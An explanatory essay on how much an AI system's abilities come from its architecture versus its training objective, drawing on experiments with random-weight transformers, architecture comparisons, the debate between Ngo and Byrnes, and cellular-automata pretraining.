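# Does Intelligence Depend on the Training Objective? Architecture, Objective and Judgement in AI Systems

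## Architecture, objective and trained system

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Engineers first fix the network's design, called its architecture. They then choose a training objective, a quantity that an automatic procedure raises or lowers by adjusting the numbers inside the network. The architecture and the objective are separate choices, and it isn't obvious how much of a network's intelligence, if it has any, comes from each.

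Suppose engineers train two large networks with the same architecture. They train one from scratch, the constant model, to output the letter "A" whatever anyone types in. They train the other, the text model, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code. If someone types in half a sonnet, the constant model prints A, while the text model continues the sonnet. Both networks may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and training them may have used equal amounts of electricity. Which of them is intelligent?

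The text model looks like the better candidate, perhaps because it can do much more, or perhaps because its builders trained it for something more demanding. Both explanations favour the text model, so comparing the two networks cannot show which is right. It helps to add a third network, the untrained model, which has the same architecture but still has the random internal values it started with. The untrained model already has whatever the architecture supplies by itself.

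### How training sets the weights

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a neural network as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a number called a weight. Each node multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The architecture is the way the layers connect. It stays fixed while training changes the weights. Together, the architecture and weights determine the network's output for any input.

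Most current language models share an architecture called the transformer. It first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's list, so the list for "it" can carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. At the end, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

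Training needs a measure of how badly the network did, and engineers call this measure the loss. For next-token prediction the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, show that for a single token it reduces to

loss = −log p(correct token)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text runs "The square root of 4 is" and the next token is "2". If the network gave "2" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If it gave "2" a probability of only 0.01, the loss is about 4.61. A probability of 1 would bring the loss to zero. The wrong tokens don't appear in the formula, but they matter anyway, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and anything that goes to a wrong token is lost to the right one.

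The procedure that lowers the loss is gradient descent. For every weight w, the computer works out how much the loss L would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over millions or billions of examples. How much each example changes the network depends on how wrong the network was. Just before it produces probabilities, the network gives each token a raw score, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1. At p = 0.01 the slope is −0.99, so training raises the score strongly, while at p = 0.99 it is only −0.01. The constant model can get p close to 1 on every example, and after that training barely changes it.

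All of this fits into one short file. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published such a program, which trains a tiny transformer on a list of names. In *microgpt*, he calls it "the complete algorithm". The transformer has a vocabulary of 27 tokens, the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name, and 4,192 weights, all random at first. A single line of code states the loss. A network that guessed evenly among the 27 tokens would have a loss of −log(1/27), about 3.3. The loss fell from there to about 2.37 over a thousand steps, according to Karpathy's account, which a commenter quotes in the forum discussion of b44's *Microgpt is a GPT you can visualize in the browser*. This means the probability given to the correct token rose from under 4 percent to a little over 9.

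The same file would produce a miniature constant model if one line were changed so that the correct token is always "a", whichever letter comes next in the name. The architecture and the loss formula would stay the same, so the two objectives differ only in which token counts as correct.

### What random weights already do

A common idealisation is that an untrained model gives every token the same probability. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) makes this assumption in one of its theorems, where each token has probability 1/|V| and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The loss is then log |V|, or about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

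Real networks with random weights predict some tokens more often than others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed thousands of random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded the top prediction each time. In a network of 1.2 billion weights, with inputs 1,024 tokens long, one token was the top prediction for as many as 10.2 percent of the inputs. If all tokens were equally likely, the figure would be about 0.002 percent. When the experimenters drew new random weights, a different token took its place. The size of the effect varied a lot with the design, and in a small network of the LLaMA-2 type no token got above 0.09 percent. Still, a large untrained model can behave a little like the constant model.

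In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned weights inside the layers of real language models with random numbers, producing 156 untrained versions. They then ran 96 long documents through the trained and untrained networks and measured how the lists of numbers representing the text changed from layer to layer. Most of the untrained versions drifted towards one of two extremes. With small random weights, the differences among the tokens of a document mostly disappeared, while with large ones, different documents became hard to tell apart. The eight trained models, which came from five families of architecture and four institutions, all settled in the same region between these extremes. The result shows that training changes how text moves through the whole stack of layers as well as which token comes out at the end,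 but this geometric finding does not by itself show what a network can do.

A partly trained network is easy to confuse with the untrained model. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes networks whose embeddings were trained while their inner layers were left random. These networks wrote largely grammatical text, though it was less coherent than text from fully trained networks.

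### After pretraining

The text model has gone through only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a current model, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in the training data.

A network fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so developers train it further, a step called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the network on requests paired with good responses, still with the cross-entropy loss. In preference alignment, they show it pairs of responses that people have ranked and use a reward to make the preferred kind of response more likely. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet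 5.5, released in September 2026, had "substantial post-training". According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training.

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the network's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a finished predictor. "Trained to predict the next token" therefore fully describes the text model's objective but only part of a commercial chatbot's. Some critics say that such systems cannot be intelligent because they are "just" predictors, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument.

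The word "intelligent" is also applied to different things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses "intelligent system" for the procedure that generates and trains a network, and calls the finished network a "skill program". On that usage, the constant model and the text model are both skill programs, and one should measure the intelligence of the procedure that produced them. But people who ask whether a chatbot is intelligent usually mean the trained network that answers them.

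### Three senses of "trivial"

"Trivial" can mean that an objective is short to state, easy to satisfy or worthless to achieve, and an objective can have one of these properties without the others. The claim that the constant model is unintelligent because its objective is trivial is therefore ambiguous, as is the same claim when people make it about the text model.

| Objective | Short to state? | Easy to satisfy? | Worthless to achieve? |
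|---|---|---|---|
| Print one symbol | Yes | Yes | Yes, in nearly any setting |
| Predict text | Yes | No | Disputable |
| Maximise paperclips | Yes | No | Yes, beyond what offices need |

A rubber stamp perfectly satisfies the objective of printing one symbol. The objective of predicting text is also simple to state, taking one line of code in Karpathy's program, but a device as simple as a stamp cannot meet it. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is a sentence that says who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A network that gives "Virginia Woolf" a high probability there, and gives other names a high probability after other titles, must have learned some facts about books. No predictor could reduce the loss to zero on ordinary text, because people finish the same sentence in different ways. Many people pay for what a network can do once it predicts text well, though few care about predicting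 a web page for its own sake.

A stock example in writing about the dangers of AI is a very capable machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything within reach into paperclips. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the example to argue that a system of any level of intelligence could, without contradiction, have any final goal, including a catastrophic one. If that is right, a worthless goal is no evidence that the system pursuing it is stupid. The example should be applied to training with care, because making paperclips is the machine's own goal, whereas a training objective is a quantity that the builders' procedure optimises. A network trained to predict the next token need not have any goal of predicting tokens.

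Ease is the sense of "trivial" most relevant to what a network must be able to do. Here, an unqualified "trivial objective" therefore means one that a very simple mechanism can satisfy perfectly. Printing one symbol is trivial in this sense, but predicting text and maximising paperclips are not.

### Four kinds of dependence

Someone who says that intelligence depends on the training objective could have any of four claims in mind.

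The first claim, causal dependence, is that the objective determines which abilities a system develops. For example, one might say that training on text gave a network the ability to translate, and that training it to print "A" would not have. Experiments can test this, at least in principle, by holding the architecture fixed and changing the objective.

Constitutive dependence is the claim that what the builders trained a system for is part of what makes it intelligent or not. On this view, two networks could give the same answers to every question and only one be intelligent, because only one came out of the right kind of training. Gershman (2025) takes a related view in *Subjective functions* when he suggests that an important characteristic of human-like intelligence may be the ability to make up new objectives for oneself. But this concerns objectives that an agent produces, and one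 could accept it without caring which objective a trainer used.

Knowing the objective may also change what a system's behaviour is evidence for, and this is evidential dependence. For example, a network's perfect exam score proves little if its builders trained it on the answer key. Millière and Buckner argue that performance on a task is only defeasible evidence of competence, partly because test questions can leak into the training data.

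The last claim, psychological dependence, is that people judge a system differently once they learn its objective, whether or not they should. For example, readers might think an essay is clever until they hear that a text predictor wrote it. Lin cites studies in which human-like features of an interface changed users' judgements of accuracy and risk. Those studies make it plausible that judgements depend on things other than performance, but they concern interfaces rather than training objectives, so the claim about objectives needs its own experiments.

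A person can accept one of these claims and deny another. An engineer who is sure that only a demanding objective will ever produce a network that can translate accepts causal dependence. Suppose the random numbers in an untrained model happened to match the text model's weights exactly. She may well say that this network is exactly as intelligent as the text model, since it would do the same things in the same way. In that case she denies constitutive dependence. Her colleague thinks that the untrained network has no intelligence, and he also believes that most people never consider how a machine was trained. He accepts constitutive dependence and denies psychological dependence. A teacher who throws out the exam score because of the answer key is relying on evidential dependence, and she can do so while holding that a network's intelligence consists entirely in what it can do now.

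In practice, it is often unclear which claim an argument relies on. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing about GPT-3, an early large language model, granted that it was superb at its "designed-in goal of extrapolating text". But he added that the main goal of human language is to express and perceive intentions, and that the program was not even set up to take in or put out intentions. One can read this causally, as a prediction that training on text will not build the ability to deal with intentions, which experiments on later networks could support or undermine. Those experiments would not affect the argument if one reads it constitutively, as a claim that a network with the wrong designed-in goal lacks human language competence however well it performs.

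## What the architecture contributes

The architecture determines which functions a network could compute, regardless of how it is trained. A function here is a rule that gives an output for every input, such as "whatever the text, print A" or "given a chess position, print a good move". The architecture fixes a formula f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the full list of weights. Each choice of w gives one function, and training picks one by setting the weights. The range of functions available is the architecture's expressive power.

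A large transformer can compute the text model's function and also the constant model's, and surprisingly few weights need to change to get from one to the other. In the GPT-2 type of network that Li and colleagues studied, the last step before the network scores the tokens is a normalisation. It turns the final list of numbers, x, into

γ × (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the list, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned weights, one of each for every place in the list. Suppose an engineer takes a trained text model and sets every γ to zero. The text then drops out of the formula, the result is β for any input, and with a suitable β the network always prints "A". In the network with 1.2 billion weights, each list has 2,048 numbers. She would have overwritten 4,096 weights and left all the others as they were.

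An architecture's capability is the range of functions that a network built on it could compute. A network can have an extremely capable architecture and still compute something trivial, as the constant model does when it prints A for every input.

Expressive power also has limits, which differ between designs. The main alternative to the transformer is the recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that transformers cannot robustly represent some tasks that require updating a record step by step, such as tracking which cup hides a ball through a long series of shuffles. Modern recurrent networks can represent such tasks, but their limited memory makes it hard for them to copy and recall long passages. The paper also proves that a hybrid of the two designs can express certain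 problems about running computer code that neither can express alone.

### Does a human-level setting of the weights exist?

Engineers currently use rewards to train networks with some memory to control agents. It is easy to argue that some setting of such a network's weights would match a person's abilities. The number of possible settings is enormous, and a transformer with unlimited external memory can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. A simpler argument is that if an intelligent program can be written at all, some large enough network has a setting that makes the agent walk to the nearest computer and type in that program from memory. Most people would feel that this shouldn't count, since the agent would only be reciting.

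One argument against calling these networks intelligent is that they react to what they observe by something like instinct, without comparing the likely results of different actions or searching for the best explanation of what they perceive. But people who hold this view should still grant that, for any finite list of tasks and situations, a big enough network could store a good response to each, as a giant lookup table would. The disagreement is then partly about whether stored responses count as intelligence, which is a matter of definition.

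Even if the setting does exist, not much follows. A random number generator connected to a compiler could, with extreme luck, have produced an intelligent program in the 1980s, but this doesn't make the computers of the 1980s intelligent.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) proves that, for any chosen transformer, a large enough random transformer of similar structure and without normalisation layers contains a subnetwork that approximates it. The subnetwork is what remains after deleting some connections, with no weights changed. A large enough untrained model of this kind therefore contains something close to a smaller text model. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of such subnetworks as settled and finding them as the open problem. Its proposed method takes about as much computation as ordinary training. This is to be expected, because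 choosing which of a billion connections to keep takes a billion yes-or-no decisions. Nothing in the random network indicates which decisions are right, so that information has to come from the data and the objective.

### What random networks can already do

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas measured how much training it takes to get something useful out of a random network, which existence proofs don't show. Their main networks had two random inner layers with about 25 million weights. They trained only the embeddings and the final step that produces the scores for tokens. For one task, checking whether brackets balance, the trained part came to about 90,000 weights, less than half a percent of the total.

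The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts. Width is the number of entries in each list inside the network. The last column is for a fully trained LSTM of width 1,024, an older kind of recurrent network.

| Task | Random inner layers, width 1,024 | Random inner layers, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding a value in a list | 100% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
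| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 53.0% |
| Checking brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some abilities are present in a transformer before training and need only the right encoding of inputs and outputs. This seems a fair description of the bracket task, where little could be trained. It fits addition modulo 199 less well. That task works like moving a hand around a clock face with 199 hours, and the trained embeddings had arranged the numbers in a circle, which is a good part of the solution. When the experimenters trained only the output step, accuracy on new sums was 0.4 percent.

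The random networks did much worse when they had to store a lot of information. Zhong and Andreas tested narrower networks, of width 128, on memorising 262,144 arbitrary associations. The fully trained network got 80.5 percent of them right, and the one with random inner layers got 4.5 percent. On simple children's stories, the best random network reached a loss of 2.64, against 1.35 for full training. This means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 7 percent, compared with 26 percent for the fully trained network. A fully trained network of width 32 did about as well as the best random one with less than a tenth as many trainable weights. Zhong and Andreas suggest that training the embeddings steers the computation into a small part of the space available to the network, where a suitable procedure already exists. Addition needs only a few dimensions of that space, whereas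 language seems to need many more.

A later experiment left less of the network random. In attention, each token has a query and each earlier token has a key, and the better the two match, the more information passes from the earlier token to the later one. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the weights that produce queries and keys at their random values and trained everything else. On educational web pages, the partly frozen network had a loss of 3.16, compared with 3.05 for a fully trained network. The gap was wider on Wikipedia articles (3.07 compared with 2.78). The partly frozen network found values in a list with 97 percent accuracy.

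Dong and colleagues also tried a version in which attention mixed the tokens in a fixed random pattern that didn't depend on their content. This network could still add ten-digit numbers perfectly, but its loss on the web pages rose to 4.08, and its accuracy at finding values in a list fell to 11 percent. Language modelling seems to need an architecture that routes information according to the content of the text, though the weights that control the routing can stay random with a modest drop in performance. This is one of the clearest cases of an architecture contributing something by itself.

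Random layers are a poor substitute for trained ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained language model, with six frozen random layers of the same width. The random layers supported some learning on copying and addition, but the training loss levelled off well above the loss with Gemma's layers, and also above that of an LSTM with a matching number of weights.

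In all these experiments, the objective still determined the task. Random layers of the same design added numbers or checked brackets depending on what the experimenters trained the embeddings to do, and the untrained model, whose embeddings are also random, did neither. Some trace of the random starting values does survive training. Li and colleagues could use models' initial token preferences to tell apart models that differed only in those values, even after extensive training. But this trace only helps identify a network and is little evidence of its abilities.

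### Changing the architecture under one objective

Training different architectures on the same objective, next-token prediction, shows more directly what the architecture adds. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers and LSTMs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated the gap at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017. Most of the transformer refinements they tested, such as different normalisation, each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their networks had at most 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the figures for larger scales are extrapolations.

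Newer recurrent networks have caught up with transformers. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 networks, with between 80 million and 7 billion weights, on the same data with the same recipe. The xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, reached a lower loss than the transformer at every level of compute they compared. Beck and two colleagues work at NXAI, the company that publishes the code, so an independent replication would be useful. They explain the result by network size. The best networks of both kinds fall near a single line relating size to loss, and recurrent layers need less computation, so the same amount of compute can train a larger xLSTM. If this explanation is right, much of the better architecture's contribution is computational efficiency.

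Merrill and colleagues ran the cleanest large comparison of architectures. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion weights, replaced three of every four attention layers with recurrent ones, and trained this hybrid on 6 trillion tokens in a pretraining setup close to the original. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with 49 percent fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35 percent fewer.

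At the end of pretraining, the hybrid scored higher in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in writing code (17.1 against 19.6). After a further stage of training it led in all five main test areas, including code, although some details of that stage differed between the two models. Merrill and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious why the ability to solve certain formal problems should help with an exam like MMLU. They argue mathematically that an architecture able to express more tasks can learn from less data, even on tasks unrelated to the additional ones.

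Architectures also differ on particular skills, though bad tuning is easily mistaken for a limit of the design. Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network that had a reputation for being bad at copying. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that a Mamba network with 150 million weights copied text with 16 percent accuracy when it had 24 narrow layers and 100 percent when it had 12 wider ones. Mamba also worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, whereas the transformer was much less sensitive to the learning rate. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026), which tested networks on learning from examples in their input, the architectures again differed in the resources they needed. The smallest transformer to score above 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2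 network that did.

So under one demanding objective, changing the architecture mostly changed the resources needed for an ability and moved some scores by a few points. Changing the objective to printing "A" would remove nearly every ability, whatever the architecture. But this comparison slightly overstates the objective's importance, because engineers only train large networks on designs that already look promising. A poor design can also remove abilities. When Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain running total of the tokens, accuracy at finding a value in a list was only 17.7 percent.

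### The dispute over architecture and environment

The same question divides people who ask what it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle roughly as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* that the training environment (the tasks and data, and the feedback they provide) may matter more than it seems to. He contrasted two hypotheses. Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would push a powerful enough network towards general intelligence. Under the hard paths hypothesis, few would, and most networks would get stuck with narrow skills.

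Ngo's best evidence for hard paths is the history of games. People once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess or Go well. Engineers then built systems that played these games superbly and could do nothing else. Ngo argues that training rewards performance on the task at hand, and that there is no principled method for rewarding a network for solving it in a way that would carry over to very different tasks.

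Ngo argues that evolution producing general intelligence without anyone designing the environment for it is only weak evidence that such design is unnecessary, because only creatures whose environment produced general intelligence would be around to ask the question. He also imagines other animals with as many neurons as humans and no extra energy needs. He expects that most of them would never reach advanced mathematics, perhaps because they are too solitary for language to be useful or have no limbs suited to complex tools.

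Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought the environment was already rich enough, because GPT-3 had picked up a wide range of human-like concepts just from predicting text. He attributed GPT-3's limits to "having the wrong architecture, not the wrong environment". His strongest reason was that transformers learn more than simpler networks do from the same data, so a future architecture might learn even more and reach general intelligence on the task that GPT-3 was trained on.

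Ngo accepted that architectures would become more powerful, but he held that what they learn comes from the environment. GPT-3 wrote well, arguably without being able to reason. Ngo took this as evidence, though weaker than the evidence from chess programs, that a system can predict text well without general intelligence. Another commenter thought that environments were plainly not the bottleneck, since the lack of a simulator with the right rules had never stopped anyone from mastering Go. But Ngo was asking whether better environments would bring general intelligence closer, and we can't tell that from success at Go.

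Ngo and Byrnes disagree about whether reasoning is part of the architecture and learning method or part of what a network happens to learn. One could test this by keeping text prediction and changing the design. Comparisons between transformers and recurrent networks do this, and the modest gains at large scale slightly favour Ngo's view. They are not a fair test of Byrnes's view, however, because he expected the successful design to differ much more from today's networks and to search for explanations of its input while it runs. Language models since GPT-3 have become far better at reasoning, and most are still transformers, which is evidence against the idea that the transformer was the obstacle. But developers also added much more data and computing, as well as rewards for correct answers, so the improvement doesn't show that the environment was the obstacle.

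Byrnes's work on the brain gives the objective a larger role than his remark about GPT-3 suggests. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains his theory that the brain has two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing little and can learn almost anything. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. On this theory, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other largely because their steering subsystems reward different things, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure. The essay says the details are far from validated, but it cites a 2023 study of mouse brains that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put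 most of its specific instructions there.

If Byrnes is right about the brain, architecture and objective are harder to separate there than in a transformer. A transformer can have 96 layers or 112 with the same objective. But a brain-like design would have one part that learns to predict what it will perceive and others that learn to predict rewards, so specifying the design would include specifying several of its objectives.

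## What the objective demands

How much the cross-entropy loss requires of a network depends on the data. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit. The formula is the same whether the network is predicting a page of identical letters, which requires almost nothing of it, or a library, which requires a great deal. A training objective is therefore the formula together with the data that determine which token is correct.

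### Three worked losses

For the constant model, the correct token is always "A". The best possible loss is 0 bits, since log 1 = 0, and a single weight can bring a network arbitrarily close to it. Many networks have a bias for each token, a number that they add to the token's score whatever the input. Suppose there are 27 tokens, the bias for "A" is 20, and everything else that contributes to the scores is zero. Then, even if the network has no layers that read the text, "A" gets a probability of e²⁰/(e²⁰ + 26), and the loss is less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

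Now suppose that the data are records of fair coin flips. If the network gives heads a probability of p every time, then

average loss = −½ log₂ p − ½ log₂ (1 − p)

The average loss is lowest at p = ½, where it is exactly 1 bit per flip. A more confident network does worse, averaging 1.74 bits at p = 0.9. No predictor, however intelligent, can average less than 1 bit on new flips, and a network can reach that figure by giving heads and tails equal scores. A large network might memorise the flips in its training data, but this would only make it overconfident about new ones. So a loss that stays high doesn't show that a task is demanding. Predicting coin flips is as trivial as printing "A" if satisfying an objective perfectly means doing as well as any predictor could.

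A network can also be trained to predict written sums of two-digit numbers, such as "47+35=82". There are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 8,100 sums. If the numbers are random, no amount of learning can bring the average loss on each one below log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. The loss on the answer is zero if the network can add, and about 7.5 bits if it guesses evenly among the 179 possible answers. But a network that stored all 8,100 sums in a table would also have zero loss on the answer, so a network can do perfectly on two-digit sums without learning to add.

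A table of every sum of two ten-digit numbers would need about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ entries. A network with a trillion weights would have to store 81 million answers per weight. Memorising the training examples wouldn't help much either, because after a billion different sums, the chance that a new random one had already come up is about one in 81 billion. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. If a network of limited size gets new ten-digit sums right, it must have found some procedure, though not necessarily the one schools teach.

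### Structure and noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the difference between these cases into a formula. Imagine sending someone a dataset by sending a program that predicts it, followed by whatever extra information the program needs to get every symbol right. The expected length of the message in bits is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is its expected loss on the data X. Among all programs that run within some time limit, take the one that makes the total smallest. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can find. The loss that remains is the time-bounded entropy, or noise.

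Coin flips have a lot of noise and almost no structure, and a sequence that repeats one symbol has almost none of either. Written sums have noise in the numbers to be added and structure in the answers. But a program for addition is short, so even ten-digit sums have little structure on this measure. This seems right, since a network trained only on sums would at best learn to add.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a new state to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

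Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, the models made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly. The three rules are equally short, and the loss formula was the same for each. The loss formula and the simplicity of the process that generated the data are therefore not enough to predict how much a network has to learn.

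Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts from the data, and that this structure may or may not help with another task.

### From predicting text to modelling its source

Ordinary text has more structure than sums do, and many people have argued that predicting it well enough would require a model of the world that produced it. The writer Gwern gave a detailed version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3. Gwern follows an imaginary network through training, using rough figures for the loss, and considers what the network must have learned by the time it reaches each one.

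| Loss, in bits per character | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces come |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | How to form sentences that mean something |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people use when they do the same task |

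The later improvements are small in bits but require much more of the network. One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that hasn't learned how names relate to gender might split its probability evenly between "he" and "she", which adds 1 bit to its loss, or only about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead reduces the loss even less, because it rarely matters. Gwern concludes that the last fraction of a bit contains most of what we think of as intelligence, and that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

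The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates the argument with an example in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* In a transcript on the internet, a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. To predict the answer, a network has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how the professor will apply that knowledge. The institute argues that a network that can predict a novel answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

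The word "novel" matters because it rules out memorisation, just as the number of ten-digit sums does. But prediction comes in degrees. Suppose a network narrows the professor's answer down to ten candidates and gives each a probability of 0.1. Its loss is 3.3 bits, which may be far better than a network that has learned no physics could manage, yet it still can't identify the right answer. The argument is convincing for a predictor that reliably gets such answers right, but much weaker for one that only does well on average.

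### From the best predictor to an actual network

Gwern also thought that the argument, taken alone, was too much like a magic trick. If the loss got low enough, the network would have to be intelligent, but the argument doesn't show that training would ever get the loss that low. There might not be enough text in the world. The network might be too small, or have an architecture that could never learn abstraction. It might also use all its capacity to learn more facts and surface patterns.

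Another problem is that the loss is an average, so two networks can have the same loss even if one has learned how pronouns work and the other has memorised extra song lyrics. We therefore can't infer from the loss which abilities a network has, unless the loss is so low that no ability could be missing.

The small size of the benefit, 0.014 bits per character, seems a less serious obstacle to learning, because training adjusts the network token by token and pushes hardest where the network is most wrong. When the network gives "she" a probability of 0.5, the push on that token's score is fifty times as strong as for a token that it predicts with a probability of 0.99. The average benefit is small because most characters in the sentence have nothing to do with gender. Training has more difficulty with abilities that matter in only a few passages, each of them different.

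Gwern's own explanation of why training might succeed anyway is that "neural nets are lazy". They learn superficial patterns and memorised fragments first because these are the easiest to find. He guesses that tens of thousands of memorised sums would fit in the space that a general procedure for addition takes up, so on a small dataset memorising is the simpler solution. On a large and varied dataset, the memorised table would have to keep growing, and at some point the procedure becomes the simplest way to predict the data.

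GPT-3, trained only to predict text, persuaded him. It could do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams, and pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. This is good evidence that the objective can produce abilities nobody explicitly asked for. But we can't infer a particular ability from the objective alone, because the network may have reduced its loss some other way, or may not have reduced it far enough.

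### Same architecture, different tasks

Causal dependence, the claim that the objective determines which abilities develop, is easier to test in small networks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang, Patel and colleagues trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next states of elementary cellular automata, with a single rule for each copy. They then froze the inner layers and trained only new input and output layers on unrelated tasks: an easy and a hard set of visual puzzles, predicting the moves of strong chess players, and Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps.

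Copies that had trained on more complex automata tended to do better. Zhang and colleagues measured complexity roughly by counting the distinct patterns in the data. This measure's correlation with performance was 0.73 on the easy puzzles, 0.63 on Nim, 0.44 on chess and 0.39 on the hard puzzles. Copies trained on some chaotic rules did poorly on the hard puzzles and chess, and the paper's title refers to the idea that the best rules lie between order and chaos. When the experimenters shuffled the time order of the automaton's states, the networks trained on them learned the easy puzzles much more slowly, and some never reached 80 percent accuracy.

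These results are suggestive, but a correlation of 0.39 means a straight-line relationship with complexity accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation. Except in chess, "performance" meant how quickly a network reached a fixed accuracy, and most networks eventually learned both sets of puzzles almost perfectly. It is a stretch to call this a difference in intelligence, as the paper does.

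The experiment also suggests that a trivial objective can teach more than trivial things. For each of the 256 rules, a table with eight entries determines each cell's next state, so predicting one step ahead is trivial in the sense used here, even when the patterns look complicated. But networks trained on complex rules paid more attention to the last ten states of the row, although they needed only the current one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these networks did better on other tasks because they had learned a more complicated solution than the training task required. They had also expected predicting five steps ahead to teach more than predicting one, but found the opposite.

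Attention to earlier states doesn't show that the network did anything useful with them. Training on lively data may instead simply leave the weights in a range that is easier to train further. A later experiment tested a similar possibility, using a task that no fixed eight-entry table could solve.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a 12 by 12 grid whose cells had ten possible states, with a small random network as the rule. Every training sequence had a new rule, so the language model had to infer it from the earlier grids before it could predict the later ones. After 164 million tokens of this, they trained the model on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

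Warming up on automata reduced perplexity by 4 to 6 percent in models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion weights, compared with training on the ordinary data alone. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a 6 percent reduction is about 0.09 bits per token. The automata warm-up worked better than a warm-up on about ten times as many tokens of real text. Lee and colleagues also tried starting from weights that matched some simple statistics of a trained network. This helped less than the automata, which counts against the idea that the warm-up only put the weights in a convenient range.

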